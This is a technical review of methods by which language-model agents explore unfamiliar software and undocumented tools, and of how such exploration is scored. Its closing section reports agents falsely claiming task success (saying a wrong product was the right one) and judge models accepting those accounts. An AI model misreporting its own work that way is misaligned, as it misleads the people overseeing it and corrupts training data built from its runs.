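Suppose the system has taken 100 actions on a screen. It has clicked "Save" 60 times, with an average reward of 0.05 and a prior of 0.5, and "Help" three times, with an average reward of 0.1 and a prior of 0.1. "Save" scores 0.05 + 0.5 × 10/61 ≈ 0.13, and "Help" scores 0.1 + 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.35. The system clicks "Help", although the prior for "Save" is five times as high. An action's bonus shrinks as the system repeats it, but an action with a prior of zero never receives a bonus.

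The system earns one point for reaching a new screen and another for a new transition between screens. It also earns a fraction of a point for moving to a screen where outcomes are more predictable. Outcomes can be hard to predict because two screens can look the same while the program is in different states. "Paste", for example, gives different results depending on the clipboard's contents, which the screen doesn't show. ScreenSearch measures a screen's uncertainty by how much the results of the same action vary on screens that look alike. Each screen starts with an uncertainty of 0.5, and the measured variation gradually replaces this value. After 20 actions with consistent results, the uncertainty would fall to 0.25.

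For the prior in these experiments, Solodko and Wagle tried equal probabilities, a word-matching rule and a small model trained on the system's earlier runs. The word-matching rule favours controls whose labels share words with the exploration instruction, and also favours typing into text boxes. None of these priors came from a general language model, so the results show how a prior interacts with experience, but not how well a language model's prior would do.

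One experiment compared selection rules from 50 starting points in each of three programs, with 50 actions per run. With the word-matching prior, PUCT found an average of 1.57 new states and a greedy rule found 0.10. PUCT found 4.73 when equal probabilities replaced the prior, so the plausible-looking prior hindered exploration even with a formula designed to correct it.

In a separate comparison, the word-matching rule appeared to do better. New states made up 4.10% of its screenshots, compared with 1.74% for equal probabilities. But Solodko and Wagle give the same two figures as the overall rates for Microsoft Word and PowerPoint, so the difference may come from the programs rather than the priors.

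In a small test in Notepad, the language model GPT-5.4 mini chose each action directly, without PUCT, and reached 13.7 states on average. PUCT reached 10.0 with equal probabilities and 14.3 with the prior trained on earlier runs. The test had only three starting points, too few to rank the methods.

### Storing checked skills

In OSExpert, Liu and colleagues combine systematic traversal, like that of *PADRAIG*, with a language model's knowledge. A depth-first search determines the order of exploration, and models decide which branches exist, how to follow them and whether the result is useful. The system works through a stack, a list from which it always takes the newest item:

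1. A planning model examines the opening screen, prepares a sample document if the program needs one, and puts the menus and buttons worth exploring on the stack.
2. OSExpert takes the newest item, restarts the program and replays the recorded actions that lead to that point.
3. An action model carries out the next step of the plan.
4. A feedback model classifies the result. If the operation is unfinished, the planner adds possible next steps to the stack. If it is complete, OSExpert stores the plan and actions as a skill, with a note on when to use it. If something went wrong, the feedback model explains the error and the system tries again, up to four times.
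5. If the step still fails, OSExpert records the failure.

Afterwards, a model proposes longer tasks that combine the stored skills, and the system adds those that work. Because the system goes deep before going wide, it completes some skills early, even if exploration stops before covering the whole program.

The recorded failures are useful too, because the agent can stop instead of trying repeatedly when a user asks for something that failed during exploration. This check saved more time than anything else in the design, reducing average times per task from 61–91 seconds to 28–41 seconds across the test categories. But a task may have failed only because the exploring model was too weak, in which case the agent refuses a task that is possible.

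Liu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 113 tasks in professional software. Existing agents succeeded on at most 10% of the tasks in any category, while OSExpert succeeded on 25% to 37%. Some categories are small, and the 33% for long tasks in the image editor GIMP is two tasks out of six. On four groups of the easier OSWorld tasks, OSExpert scored between zero and about four percentage points higher than the same model without exploration. Liu and colleagues explain that with so few retries, the models can hardly discover anything they don't already know.

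People also contributed to these results. The researchers wrote techniques for precise mouse work, such as tracing the outline of an object. Without these techniques, success on detailed GIMP tasks fell from 28% to 14%. The researchers also restricted exploration of the larger programs to the parts most relevant to the later tasks. Even so, OSExpert visited 721 states in GIMP, and exploring each program with GPT-5 cost about $20 to $50.

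### Writing harder tasks

OSExpert explores once and then uses what it stored. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between exploration and training, and each round of practice determines the tasks for the next. A language model writes the tasks and keeps a guidebook on the software. The guidebook starts with little more than a description of the opening screen.

One early task in LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, is to add a rectangle. When the agent succeeds, a judge model compares the screens before and after and reports that a panel has appeared with settings for colour, line width and transparency. The task writer adds these settings to the guidebook and proposes a harder task, such as drawing a green rectangle with 50% transparency. It can do this without knowing about the panel beforehand, as long as it recognises what someone might do with the settings.

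The judge also supplies the training signal by reading the whole run and identifying the first wrong step. Training makes the actions before that step more likely and the wrong action less likely. The success rate rose from 11.3% to 34.5% after three rounds in each of five programs and a final stage that combined what separate agents had learned. People scored 74.5% on the same tasks.

The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. In the code editor VS Code, the untrained agent succeeded on 13.0% of tasks. Practice with a large general-purpose model as the judge lowered this to 11.6%. Sun and colleagues then used the same method with a smaller judge they had trained on 860 checked runs, which raised the success rate to 34.8%. Penalising wrong actions as well raised it to 37.7%. All 860 runs were in the Chrome browser, so some of what the judge learned about recognising success carried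 over to other programs.

Sun and colleagues also compared their guidebook with NNetNav's method of generating tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the tasks for both. The two scored about equally in VS Code, with 42.3% for the guidebook and 43.6% for NNetNav. In Celestia, an astronomy program that the models knew less well, the guidebook scored 12.1% and NNetNav 5.1%. These figures are consistent with a test of only 33 tasks, so the gap may be two or three tasks. Sun and colleagues observed that NNetNav produced successful runs efficiently but generated many similar tasks, particularly in unfamiliar software. They suggest combining the two methods.

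### Sampling plans before actions

A model can also explore by varying its plans instead of its actions. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, use this approach during reinforcement learning on assigned tasks. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training reinforces the more successful ones. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, so the attempts need to differ in ways that affect whether they succeed.

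Raising the temperature for the whole output often produces differences that don't matter. In one example, an agent on a phone has to save a note as a .txt file, which requires opening a menu of file types. In 16 ordinary samples, the agent tapped slightly different points on the file name and never opened the menu. With strategy-guided exploration, its taps spread across the dialogue box, and one landed on the menu.

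The method makes three changes to training:

- Before each action, the model writes a short strategy describing what to do next.
- It samples the strategy at a high temperature and everything after it at a lower one, so the plans vary but the model carries them out carefully.
- In some attempts, it sees a strategy that failed earlier on the same task and has to criticise it and write a different one. In others, it sees a successful strategy and writes a new one inspired by it.

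Szot and colleagues tested strategy-guided exploration on a set of programming problems, 69% of which the original model could solve when given 2,048 attempts at each. With a single attempt at each problem, the model solved 64% after training with the best competing method and 73% after training with strategy-guided exploration, including some that the original model hadn't solved in 2,048 attempts. The competing methods also had the model write a strategy first, so the advantage came from the mixed temperatures and the use of earlier strategies.

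The improvement carried over to unseen tasks. In AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps that an agent operates by calling functions, the success rate was 66.6%, compared with 49.3% after standard training. On phone tasks it was 36.7%, compared with 21.9%. But the method depends on a model that can already think of different plans and follow them, and it barely helped a model with 600 million parameters.

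### What each method needs

| Method | Returns to saved states | Source of judgements | Trains a model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | No | Text similarity | Yes | Descriptions of states and actions |
| NNetNav | No | Judge model | Yes, after exploring | None beyond a website's address |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | Yes | The exploring model | No | A check for success |
| ScreenSearch | No | Counts of new screens and transitions | Optional | A list of on-screen controls |
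| OSExpert | Yes, by restarting and replaying | Feedback model | Yes, a small planner | Techniques for precise mouse work |
| SEAgent | No | Specially trained judge | Yes | A model to write tasks |
| Strategy-guided exploration | No | Tests supplied with each task | Yes | Assigned tasks and a capable model |

Intelligent Go-Explore is the easiest to apply to a new problem, because a prompted model makes all its decisions. But it has to search again for every problem unless someone saves the solutions. Training takes more computation at the start but can reduce the computation needed for later tasks. NNetNav, for instance, transferred some of a 70-billion-parameter model's ability to an eight-billion-parameter model.

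The choice also depends on the software. OSExpert must be able to restart a program hundreds of times and have it behave the same way on each replay, so it suits a desktop editor better than a shared online account. NNetNav and SEAgent don't need replay, but they rely on a judge, and SEAgent's results in VS Code show that practice with a poor judge can make an agent worse. Strategy-guided exploration avoids this risk where tasks come with reliable tests. Whoever writes those tasks must already know what the software is for, so the method can teach an agent to do difficult things but not to discover what an unfamiliar program can do.

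## How do agents learn what an undocumented tool does?

NNetNav, ScreenSearch and OSExpert explore software through its screens, where an agent can at least see the buttons. A callable tool has no screen, so the agent must call it and read the response to learn what the documentation leaves out.

### What the documentation leaves out

*Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two functions for reading a file, `open(path)` and `read(handle)`. The documentation lists both but doesn't describe a handle. The agent guesses that `read` takes the file's name, tries this and gets an error. It then calls `open` on the file and gets a handle, which `read` accepts. The agent can now replace its guess with a correct description of `read`, which needs the handle that `open` returns. If it doesn't save this description, it may make the same mistake in its next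 task.

Besides the order of calls, an agent may need to learn which formats and values a tool accepts, what the tool changes, and what its errors mean. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes DRAFT, a method that tests a tool with typical uses, unusual inputs, error cases and parameter limits, then updates the tool's documentation with the results.

*OpaqueToolsBench* distinguishes two kinds of opaque tool. Some behave in a simple, fixed way, but their documentation is missing or wrong. Others behave in ways that are too complicated to describe fully. The makers of a search engine, for example, can't predict how it will rank the results of every query. An agent could fully describe a simple tool, but it can learn only the general tendencies of a search engine.

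### Simulated trial and error

An early method for learning tools by using them came from Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs in the Imaginarium*. Their simulated trial and error (STE) uses a model's prior knowledge to decide what to test:

1. The model reads a tool's documentation and imagines a request that a user might make.
2. It calls the tool up to four times, reading each result or error before the next call.
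3. It answers the request and judges whether it succeeded.
4. It imagines another request, using two kinds of memory to avoid repeating itself.

The short-term memory contains full records of the latest trials, so the model can see which calls failed and why. The long-term memory lists every earlier request and whether it succeeded, and the model is prompted to write a new request that is unlike the old ones.

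Wang and colleagues ran 60 trials on each of 50 public tools, with ChatGPT as the explorer. GPT-4 then removed invalid examples, and ChatGPT reworded the rest to produce about 7,000. The table shows how often each model chose the right tool and arguments, in percent:

| Model | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Trained on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 10.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 |
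| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 30.1 | 47.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4 | 60.8 | 76.3 | Not tested |

All these models are now several generations old. The test requests also came from ChatGPT's exploration, although people checked them by hand. The scores therefore measure how well a model learned to handle the kinds of request ChatGPT generates, which may differ from what users ask.

Each part of the method helped. Llama-2 scored 73.3% with the full method, but 50.5% when the explorer didn't see the tool's responses, 53.9% without short-term memory, 59.7% without long-term memory and 60.1% without the model's judgement of its own success.

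When the model explored a weather tool with both memories, it requested 16 different attributes, including humidity and the time of sunset. Without short-term memory, it mostly requested the weather in general. Many of its requests named a day of the week, which is a sensible guess from general knowledge, but the tool doesn't accept days. Only experience with the tool could correct that guess, and the model kept repeating it because it had no record of its earlier failures. The share of usable examples fell from 78.3% to 51.7%.

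Training a model on examples of new tools can make it worse at using earlier ones. After Wang and colleagues trained a model on a second batch of tools, its score on the first batch dropped from 80.6% to 1.7%. Mixing in a tenth of the old examples kept the score at 76.1%. Written descriptions avoid this problem because an agent can read them without changing the model's weights.

### Learning during the task

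STE starts from a tool's documentation. *OpaqueToolsBench*, published in February 2026, removes most or all of that documentation in three settings and tests whether agents can write a replacement.

The function-calling setting has 150 short tasks, such as finding the area of a polygon, with two to four tools each. The researchers replaced every function's name with a label like "function_1". In the hardest version, the agent sees only these labels. The other two versions add either a description of each function or the names of its parameters.

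In the chess setting, the agent picks one of several chess engines at each turn, and that engine chooses the move. One version has four engines that each play well in one phase of the game and make random legal moves in the others. The other version has three engines of different strengths. The documentation doesn't distinguish between the engines.

In the search setting, the agent answers difficult questions with nine search tools, each covering a different part of a document collection. A second version adds a tool that searches the whole collection.

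The researchers' own method, ToolObserver, alternates between using the tools and rewriting their descriptions. An agent attempts a task, then an editor, also a language model, reads a record of the attempt and updates the descriptions. In the function-calling setting, this repeats up to ten times on the same task, and the editor is never given the correct answer. In chess and search, where the same tools appear in every task, ToolObserver prepares the descriptions on separate training tasks. The editor reads records of ten attempts at a time, with information about how well each one went. It then combines the descriptions from all the batches, keeping the claims that recur.

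*OpaqueToolsBench* illustrates the process with two question-answering tools. The agent asks both how long a person with flu is contagious. They give similar answers, but the first cites Reddit and a website called Families Fighting Flu, while the second cites the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. The editor then describes the first as a general web search that draws on online forums and the second as a source of authoritative medical answers. An agent with another medical question then has a reason to prefer the second tool. One question is weak evidence, though, since the first tool might use better sources for other topics.

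The researchers compared ToolObserver with the method in *PLAY2PROMPT* (2025), which tests each tool separately in advance and uses the results to improve the tool's documentation and examples. In the hardest function-calling version, GPT-5 (2025) completed 80% of tasks with ToolObserver's descriptions and 44% with *PLAY2PROMPT*'s. *PLAY2PROMPT*'s testing used about 1.7 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver.

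When GPT-5 was told what a function did but not what parameters it took, it repeatedly called the function with no arguments and completed no tasks. ToolObserver raised its score to 86%, compared with 95% with the original documentation. The editor needed fewer than three rounds on average, because the error messages and results showed which arguments worked.

Chess and search were harder. The table shows GPT-5's results in percent:

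| Setting and measure | No descriptions | *PLAY2PROMPT* | ToolObserver | True descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four chess specialists, best engine chosen | 23.5 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Three chess strengths, best engine chosen | 24.9 | 0.25 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Nine search tools, correct answers | 18.1 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Nine search tools and a general one, correct answers | 21.8 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

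With nine search tools, ToolObserver came close to the true descriptions and cut the average number of searches per question from 10.0 to 6.3. With the general search tool added, it raised the score by 0.3 points, or about two of the 747 test questions.

When given three engines of different strengths, ToolObserver found the strongest only 29.1% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. Its descriptions still raised the agent's playing strength from a rating of 1572 to 1756, possibly because the middle engine is good enough to beat weaker opponents.

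Some of the learned descriptions are wrong. ToolObserver recommends the opening specialist for "simplified positions, especially endgames" and says it plays quiet, low-risk moves. This engine moves at random in endgames, so the editor seems to have read a style into random moves. The editor also described three engines of different strength as if they differed in style. It said the weakest excels at forcing moves and the strongest at defence, without mentioning that one is better than the other.

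The descriptions from *PLAY2PROMPT*, by contrast, explain in detail how to write a chess position as input, but not when to use each engine. An agent can learn a tool's input format from separate calls, but it has to see the engines' moves in actual games to learn where each one plays well.

### Exploring before the task arrives

With ToolObserver, the user has to wait while the agent experiments with unfamiliar functions. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead have the agent explore a new environment once, before it receives any tasks. They call this dynamics grounding because the agent learns how the environment changes in response to its actions.

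A language model first writes ten exploration goals. For a website, each goal comes from an invented user, such as a first-time visitor who wants to see what happens when they search for a flight without choosing a date. For a set of functions, the model reads the documentation and looks for anything unclear, such as whether a function that creates a file accepts a full path or only a name. Before it stops, the agent is also prompted to consider whether it has tested unclear parameters, unexpected outputs and errors.

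After each action, a model writes a rule that gives the starting state, the action and what changed. In Chen and colleagues' flight example, the agent predicts that a button marked "Go" will show a list of flights, but the button opens a calendar. The agent receives the rules collected so far, which encourages it to try something new. Another model then removes rules that are repetitive or obvious, such as the rule that scrolling down shows more of the page. Exploration produced 334 rules for each WebArena site, and between 18 and 53 remained after filtering. The agent's prompt includes the remaining rules when it is given a task.

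On a set of multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the rules raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 55.5% to 64.0%. Without the filter, the success rate was 61.0%.

The WebArena results are less clear. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's overall success rate rose from 30% to 35%, with the largest gain on tasks that involve several websites, from 2% to 23%, or from one success to 11 out of 48. The 2% starting score was unusually low, since the weaker GPT-4o mini solved 12% of the same tasks without exploring. On three of the five individual sites, the rules lowered GPT-4.1's score by three or four points. Weighting each site's score by its number of tasks gives an overall rise from 33.8% to 34.6%, much smaller than the reported gain.

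The evidence for GPT-4o mini is stronger. Its overall score rose from 12% to 18%, it improved on all five sites, and the site scores match the reported total. It did just as well when it explored for itself as when GPT-4.1 explored for it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that rules help less on conventional sites, where they mostly repeat what the model already expects and make the prompt longer. Exploring one site uses about seven million tokens, so the method makes most sense for software that an agent will use often and that behaves in unexpected ways.

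They also tested a method that needs no exploration. It adjusts the model's output slightly at each step to favour the wording of the current page, so that, for example, the agent clicks "Go" instead of looking for a "Search" button. This raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 17% to 18% on WebArena, while exploration raised it to 20%.

### Saving what the tools returned

A rule or description can leave out a detail that the agent later needs, such as the format of an identifier. Mao and colleagues therefore save the tools' actual responses. Before any task, a model explores the tools during 80 short runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy that the researchers can reset. During a task, a retrieval program shows the agent up to three saved responses relevant to its next step. The agent learns from them what a file identifier looks like, but it still has to obtain its own identifier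 for the file it wants to open.

With the saved responses, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 398 of 800 BFCL tasks (49.75%), up from 334 (41.75%) without them. It used only 9% more tokens, including those used to explore. It solved 121 tasks that it had previously failed but failed 58 that it had previously solved, so the extra text sometimes hurt its performance.

A method called EasyTool reached 48.4% accuracy, close enough to Mao and colleagues' method that the difference could be due to chance, but it used twice as many tokens as the plain model. EasyTool rewrites the tools' documentation to make it clearer, without ever calling the tools. This can work on BFCL, where the tools are already documented. In the chess setting of *OpaqueToolsBench*, where EasyTool has almost nothing to rewrite, GPT-5 chose the right specialist 23.2% of the time with EasyTool's descriptions and 23.5% without them. Experimenting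 with a tool is therefore most useful when its documentation contains little information.

Mao and colleagues also varied what the agent saw. Showing it the earlier calls without the responses didn't help, so the benefit came from seeing what the tools returned. Accurate summaries of the responses worked about as well as the originals but required another pass by a model.

In another test, the model explored functions at random instead of following goals it had proposed, and 83% of the gain remained. For these tools, then, most of the benefit came from testing them at all, and using prior knowledge to choose what to test contributed about a sixth. Covering more groups of tools also helped: with half as many exploration runs, the score was 41% when the runs covered all eight groups and 38% when they covered only four.

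### Finding new uses

In most of this work, the agent learns the behaviour of a tool whose purpose someone has already decided. For example, the makers of a file reader know that "read" needs a handle, even if they never wrote it down. Finding a use means discovering something worthwhile that one or more tools can do. The agent may already know how each tool works, as when BAGEL's agent combined a graph tool with Python. However, BAGEL's demonstrations added only 2.4 points on ToolQA.

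*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) creates training data by searching for uses of tools. Its agent explores software that other people wrote, including simulated phone apps, online shops and office programs. The agent starts with tools that show how the environment is organised, moves on to those that carry out the main tasks, and then gains access to the full set. The system prioritises tools the agent has rarely used. The agent can also consult guides to common procedures and records of earlier runs.

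When an exploratory run achieves something, a model writes a request that a user might have made to get that result. The system then resets the software, and an agent carries out the request with hints from the original run. If the task changes data, a program checks that the software ends in the same state as it did in the original run, ignoring details such as timestamps. If the task is to find information, the answer must agree with what the tools returned during exploration.

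BAGEL used a judge model for this check. Comparing the final states is more reliable, but it can't show that the request describes the result properly, because the hints may have led the agent to that result anyway. So Yuan and colleagues also use judge models to compare the request with the actions and the result. They remove the hints before using the run for training.

The process produced 13,824 demonstrations, which call 350 of the 387 available tools, or 90%. The rest of the training data comes from software that language models generated. In the part where each task uses a single generated system, the demonstrations call only 40% of 4,042 tools. However, the explored software has about 36 demonstrations per available tool and the generated software has two, so the difference in coverage doesn't prove that favouring rarely used tools works.

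Yuan and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on different parts of the data and tested it on three benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service, BFCL tests function calls over several turns, and MCP-Atlas covers a wide range of tools that connect to models through a common standard. The table shows scores in percent:

| Training data | τ²-bench | BFCL | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
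| None | 52.4 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| Explored software only | 78.9 | 57.4 | 28.1 |
| Generated software only | 82.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Both | 85.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 |

The explored data was useful by itself, but adding it to the generated data improved the scores by only 2.2, 5.0 and 2.2 points. On MCP-Atlas, the gain was two more tasks out of 89. As with NNetNav, some of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model, here DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a model on data from a different exploration rule, so we can't tell from their results how much the order of tools or the preference for rarely used ones contributed.

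The method keeps a request only if it is specific, achievable and natural (something a user might plausibly ask for). This filter removes many pointless tasks, but it could also discard a valuable use that nobody would think to request.

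## How is exploration scored?

Researchers mainly score exploration by measuring how much of the software an agent reached (its coverage), whether it does better on later tasks, whether a judge model accepts the demonstrations it produced, or whether it has become better at predicting what the software will do. An agent can score well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, an agent that opens every menu without choosing anything has high coverage but may do no better on later tasks.

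### Checkpoint coverage

Ye and colleagues measure coverage with a list of checkpoints, which are facts about an environment that a thorough explorer should discover. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC) is the share of the list that a trajectory τ reaches:

ECC(τ) = (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

M is the number of checkpoints, and 1[cᵢ ∈ τ] is 1 if the trajectory reaches checkpoint cᵢ and 0 if it doesn't.

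A program compiles the list of checkpoints from a simulator's internal records. The checkpoints are places, objects and possible actions, such as opening a drawer. A place counts when the agent receives its description, an object counts when it appears after the agent handles or examines something, and an action counts when the agent carries it out successfully. The program checks these by matching text, so scoring doesn't require a judge model.

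Suppose a simulated bedroom has 20 checkpoints: five places, nine objects and six actions. One agent visits all five places, finds six objects and opens a drawer, so it reaches 12 checkpoints, or 60%. A second agent visits three places, finds four objects and carries out five actions, so it also reaches 12. The second agent has learned much more about how the room works, but both get the same score because ECC gives every checkpoint the same weight.

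Ye and colleagues tested models in three text simulations: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The models had no task and could take up to 100 steps, or stop earlier if they thought they had explored enough. Each then summarised what it had found, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks with the summary in its prompt. The table shows averages over the three simulations:

| Explorer | Coverage (%) | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate (points) |
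|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5 | +8.6 |

Training on tasks made the small models explore less. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B explored for 37 to 63 steps on average, depending on the simulation. Afterwards, it stopped within 7 to 12 steps on average.

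In one published example, a task-trained agent looked around a bedroom once, stopped, and scored zero. Its summary described households in general and named no objects it could pick up. Another agent, which Ye and colleagues had also trained to explore, took 49 steps in the same room and reached 87% of the checkpoints. It learned that it could carry only one thing at a time when it tried to pick up a laptop while holding a book.

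To train that agent, Ye and colleagues used ECC as the reward in one of every six practice runs and task success in the other five. In the household simulation, this agent covered more than the task-trained agent at every exploration budget they tested.

ECC requires a complete list of what there is to find, which a text simulator can supply but an unfamiliar website can't. The list also leaves out any use of the software that the makers didn't build into the simulator's records.

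### Coverage of a real interface

Nica, Kudlu Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, measured coverage on a private copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Their benchmark, UIExplore-Bench, counts functionalities, which are groups of controls that do the same thing. All links to code repositories count as one functionality, so an agent can't raise its score by opening one repository after another. If F_t is the set of functionalities on view at step *t*, the number observed after T steps is

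UFO@T = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ F_T|.

Three people with different levels of experience also explored the site for an hour each and observed an average of 2,382 functionalities. The human-normalised score, HUFO, divides an agent's count by this average. The most experienced person scored 114%.

Nica and colleagues tested several explorers for 2,000 actions each on three versions of the site. The table shows HUFO in percent for explorers that could read the page's code:

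| Explorer | Full site | Logged in, no repositories | New site, logged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search of links | 15.7 | 21.3 | 2.4 |
| Random actions | 44.1 | 17.4 | 3.7 |
| Breadth-first search of links | 89.5 | 30.5 | 5.8 |
| UIExplore-AlGo | 80.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 |

In UIExplore-AlGo, the researchers' own method, GPT-4o proposes goals such as "create project", and the program favours those that seem new or likely to open up more of the site. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then chooses the clicks. This approach matters most on the new site, where an explorer has to create accounts and projects before there is much to see. On the full site, breadth-first search observes more because many functionalities are only a few links away.

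A second measure counts the distinct functionalities an explorer acted on, rather than only observed, as a percentage of its steps. On the full site, breadth-first search scored 16.8% (about 336 functionalities) and UIExplore-AlGo scored 34.2% (about 684), even though breadth-first search saw more of the site.

*Clearing the Fog* (2026) makes a similar distinction on a simulated shopping site. A product counts towards breadth when it appears in search results, but towards depth only after the agent opens its page.

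The scores for UIExplore-AlGo are also uncertain, because most come from a single run. Nica and colleagues ran it three times on the site without repositories, using screenshots alone. In one run it failed to create a project and found only about as much as an agent clicking on random controls. The people explored only the full site, so the 76.4% on the new site doesn't mean the agent found three-quarters of what a person would have found there.

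### Gain on later tasks

The purpose of exploring is usually to do something better afterwards. The gain is the success rate with exploration minus the success rate without it:

Δ = S_explore − S_direct.

Ye and colleagues found that only the two explorers with the highest coverage produced gains. Among the others, more coverage didn't mean a better result. Task training cut Qwen3-4B's coverage by a third, but its summaries were less harmful afterward. The researchers think shallow or repetitive exploration fills the prompt with incomplete information. With a budget of only ten steps, even the agent they had trained to explore lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate in the household simulation.

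Training on exploration helped more consistently. After training only on tasks, Qwen3-4B solved 73.9% of them without exploring first. Training it on both tasks and exploration raised this to 77.2%, and also letting it explore before each task raised it to 79.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 68.4%, 70.9% and 73.1%. For both models, a little over half of the total improvement came from the added training alone, without any exploration before the task.

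The gain depends on which tasks the researchers choose and on how well the later agent uses the information. If the later agent fails a task, the explorer may have missed something, or it may have found everything needed and the later agent used it poorly.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates these causes by calculating the best result that anyone could achieve with what the agent found. If R* is the best possible reward, R_found is the best reward available from the agent's discoveries, and R is the reward it received, then

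R* − R = (R* − R_found) + (R_found − R).

The first bracket is the loss from poor exploration, and the second is the loss from poor use of the discoveries. Suppose an agent could have earned 10 points, could have earned at most seven using what it discovered, and actually earned four. It lost three points to poor exploration and three to poor use of its discoveries.

### Telling exploration errors from exploitation errors

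Final rewards don't show which actions were mistakes. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, classify each action using only the agent's recorded behaviour and the state of its environment.

The environment is a grid in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Some cells contain tasks, and the agent may have to complete several of them before it can complete the final one. If it finds a task too early, it has to come back later. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so general knowledge doesn't help.

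What the agent should do next depends on what it has found:

| Situation | Appropriate action |
|---|---|
| No known task is ready to complete | Explore |
| The final task is ready | Exploit, by going to it |
| Other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells are within reach | Exploit |
| Other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells are within reach | Either |

Entering a new cell or completing a task is progress and never counts as an error. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to a suitable destination. But when there are several destinations, an agent can walk back and forth forever while always getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues detect this with a stale score, which they restart whenever the agent makes progress:

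S = c + e + n.

Here, *c* is the number of loops in the agent's path since its last progress, *e* adds up the crossings beyond the first two between each pair of neighbouring cells, and *n* adds up the visits beyond the first two to each cell. If there are several possible destinations, a move that increases S is an error.

For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor it has already explored. It goes up, back to the middle, down, and back to the middle. It has been in the middle cell three times, so *n* rises from 0 to 1, and the last move is an error. If it had stopped after going up and coming back once, S would have stayed at zero. The rule allows some backtracking because even an efficient explorer sometimes has to leave a dead end.

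Park and colleagues count an error as an exploration error if the agent should have been exploring and as an exploitation error if it should have been exploiting. If either was appropriate, they count the error as both. They then divide each total by the number of steps at which that kind of action was appropriate.

The best of the 13 models tested completed every grid. Exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947 on a logarithmic scale), while exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. The design of the grid explains part of this difference, because an agent can't complete a task it never finds, and an agent that finds few tasks has few chances to make mistakes with them.

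Models with the same success rate could also behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of a run, Gemini kept visiting new cells while Claude tended to go straight to known destinations.

Many exploration errors seem to come from poor record-keeping. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, when a program gave it an organised list of visited cells, reachable new cells and tasks ready to complete. The list contained only information the model had already seen. Intelligent Go-Explore similarly did worse without its list of actions already tried.

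Park and colleagues then replaced the random names with steps in cooking pasta, so that the models could use what they already knew. GPT-4.1 succeeded in nine of 20 attempts, up from three. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded five times with either set of names. With the meaningful names, it made fewer exploitation errors but more exploration errors, so prior knowledge seems to have made it rely too soon on what it had already found.

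These error rates depend on the path an agent takes, because the path determines how often each situation arises. The researchers therefore recommend using the error rates alongside the success rate. Scoring a move also requires knowing the distance to every possible destination, which is easy to calculate on a grid but not in most software.

### Verdicts from judge models

BAGEL and NNetNav keep only the demonstrations that a judge model accepts. With s(g, τ) = 1 for an accepted pair, the collection is

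D = {(g, τ) : s(g, τ) = 1}.

A judge can mistakenly accept a failed run, which adds a wrong demonstration to the collection, or reject a successful one, which wastes the run. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted.

Precision depends on the explorer as well as the judge. If a share *p* of runs succeed, and the judge accepts a share *r* of the successes and *f* of the failures, then

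precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. If half of all runs succeed, 80% of the runs it accepts are real successes. If only a tenth succeed, as might happen in difficult software, that share falls to 31%. A judge that works well on familiar websites may therefore produce poor data in the unfamiliar software where exploration is most useful.

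*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 judge models with six human experts, who labelled 1,302 web trajectories from four models as successes or failures. None of the judge models reached a precision of 70%. NNetNav's judge, which the researchers ran with a slightly newer model, had a recall of 82.4% but a precision of 52.5%, so nearly half of the runs it accepted were failures. Lù and colleagues point out that an agent trained on a collection with so many failures will learn to do many tasks incorrectly.

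The judges often accepted an agent's account of its own actions. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and wrote that it had found the right product, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had completed the purchase.

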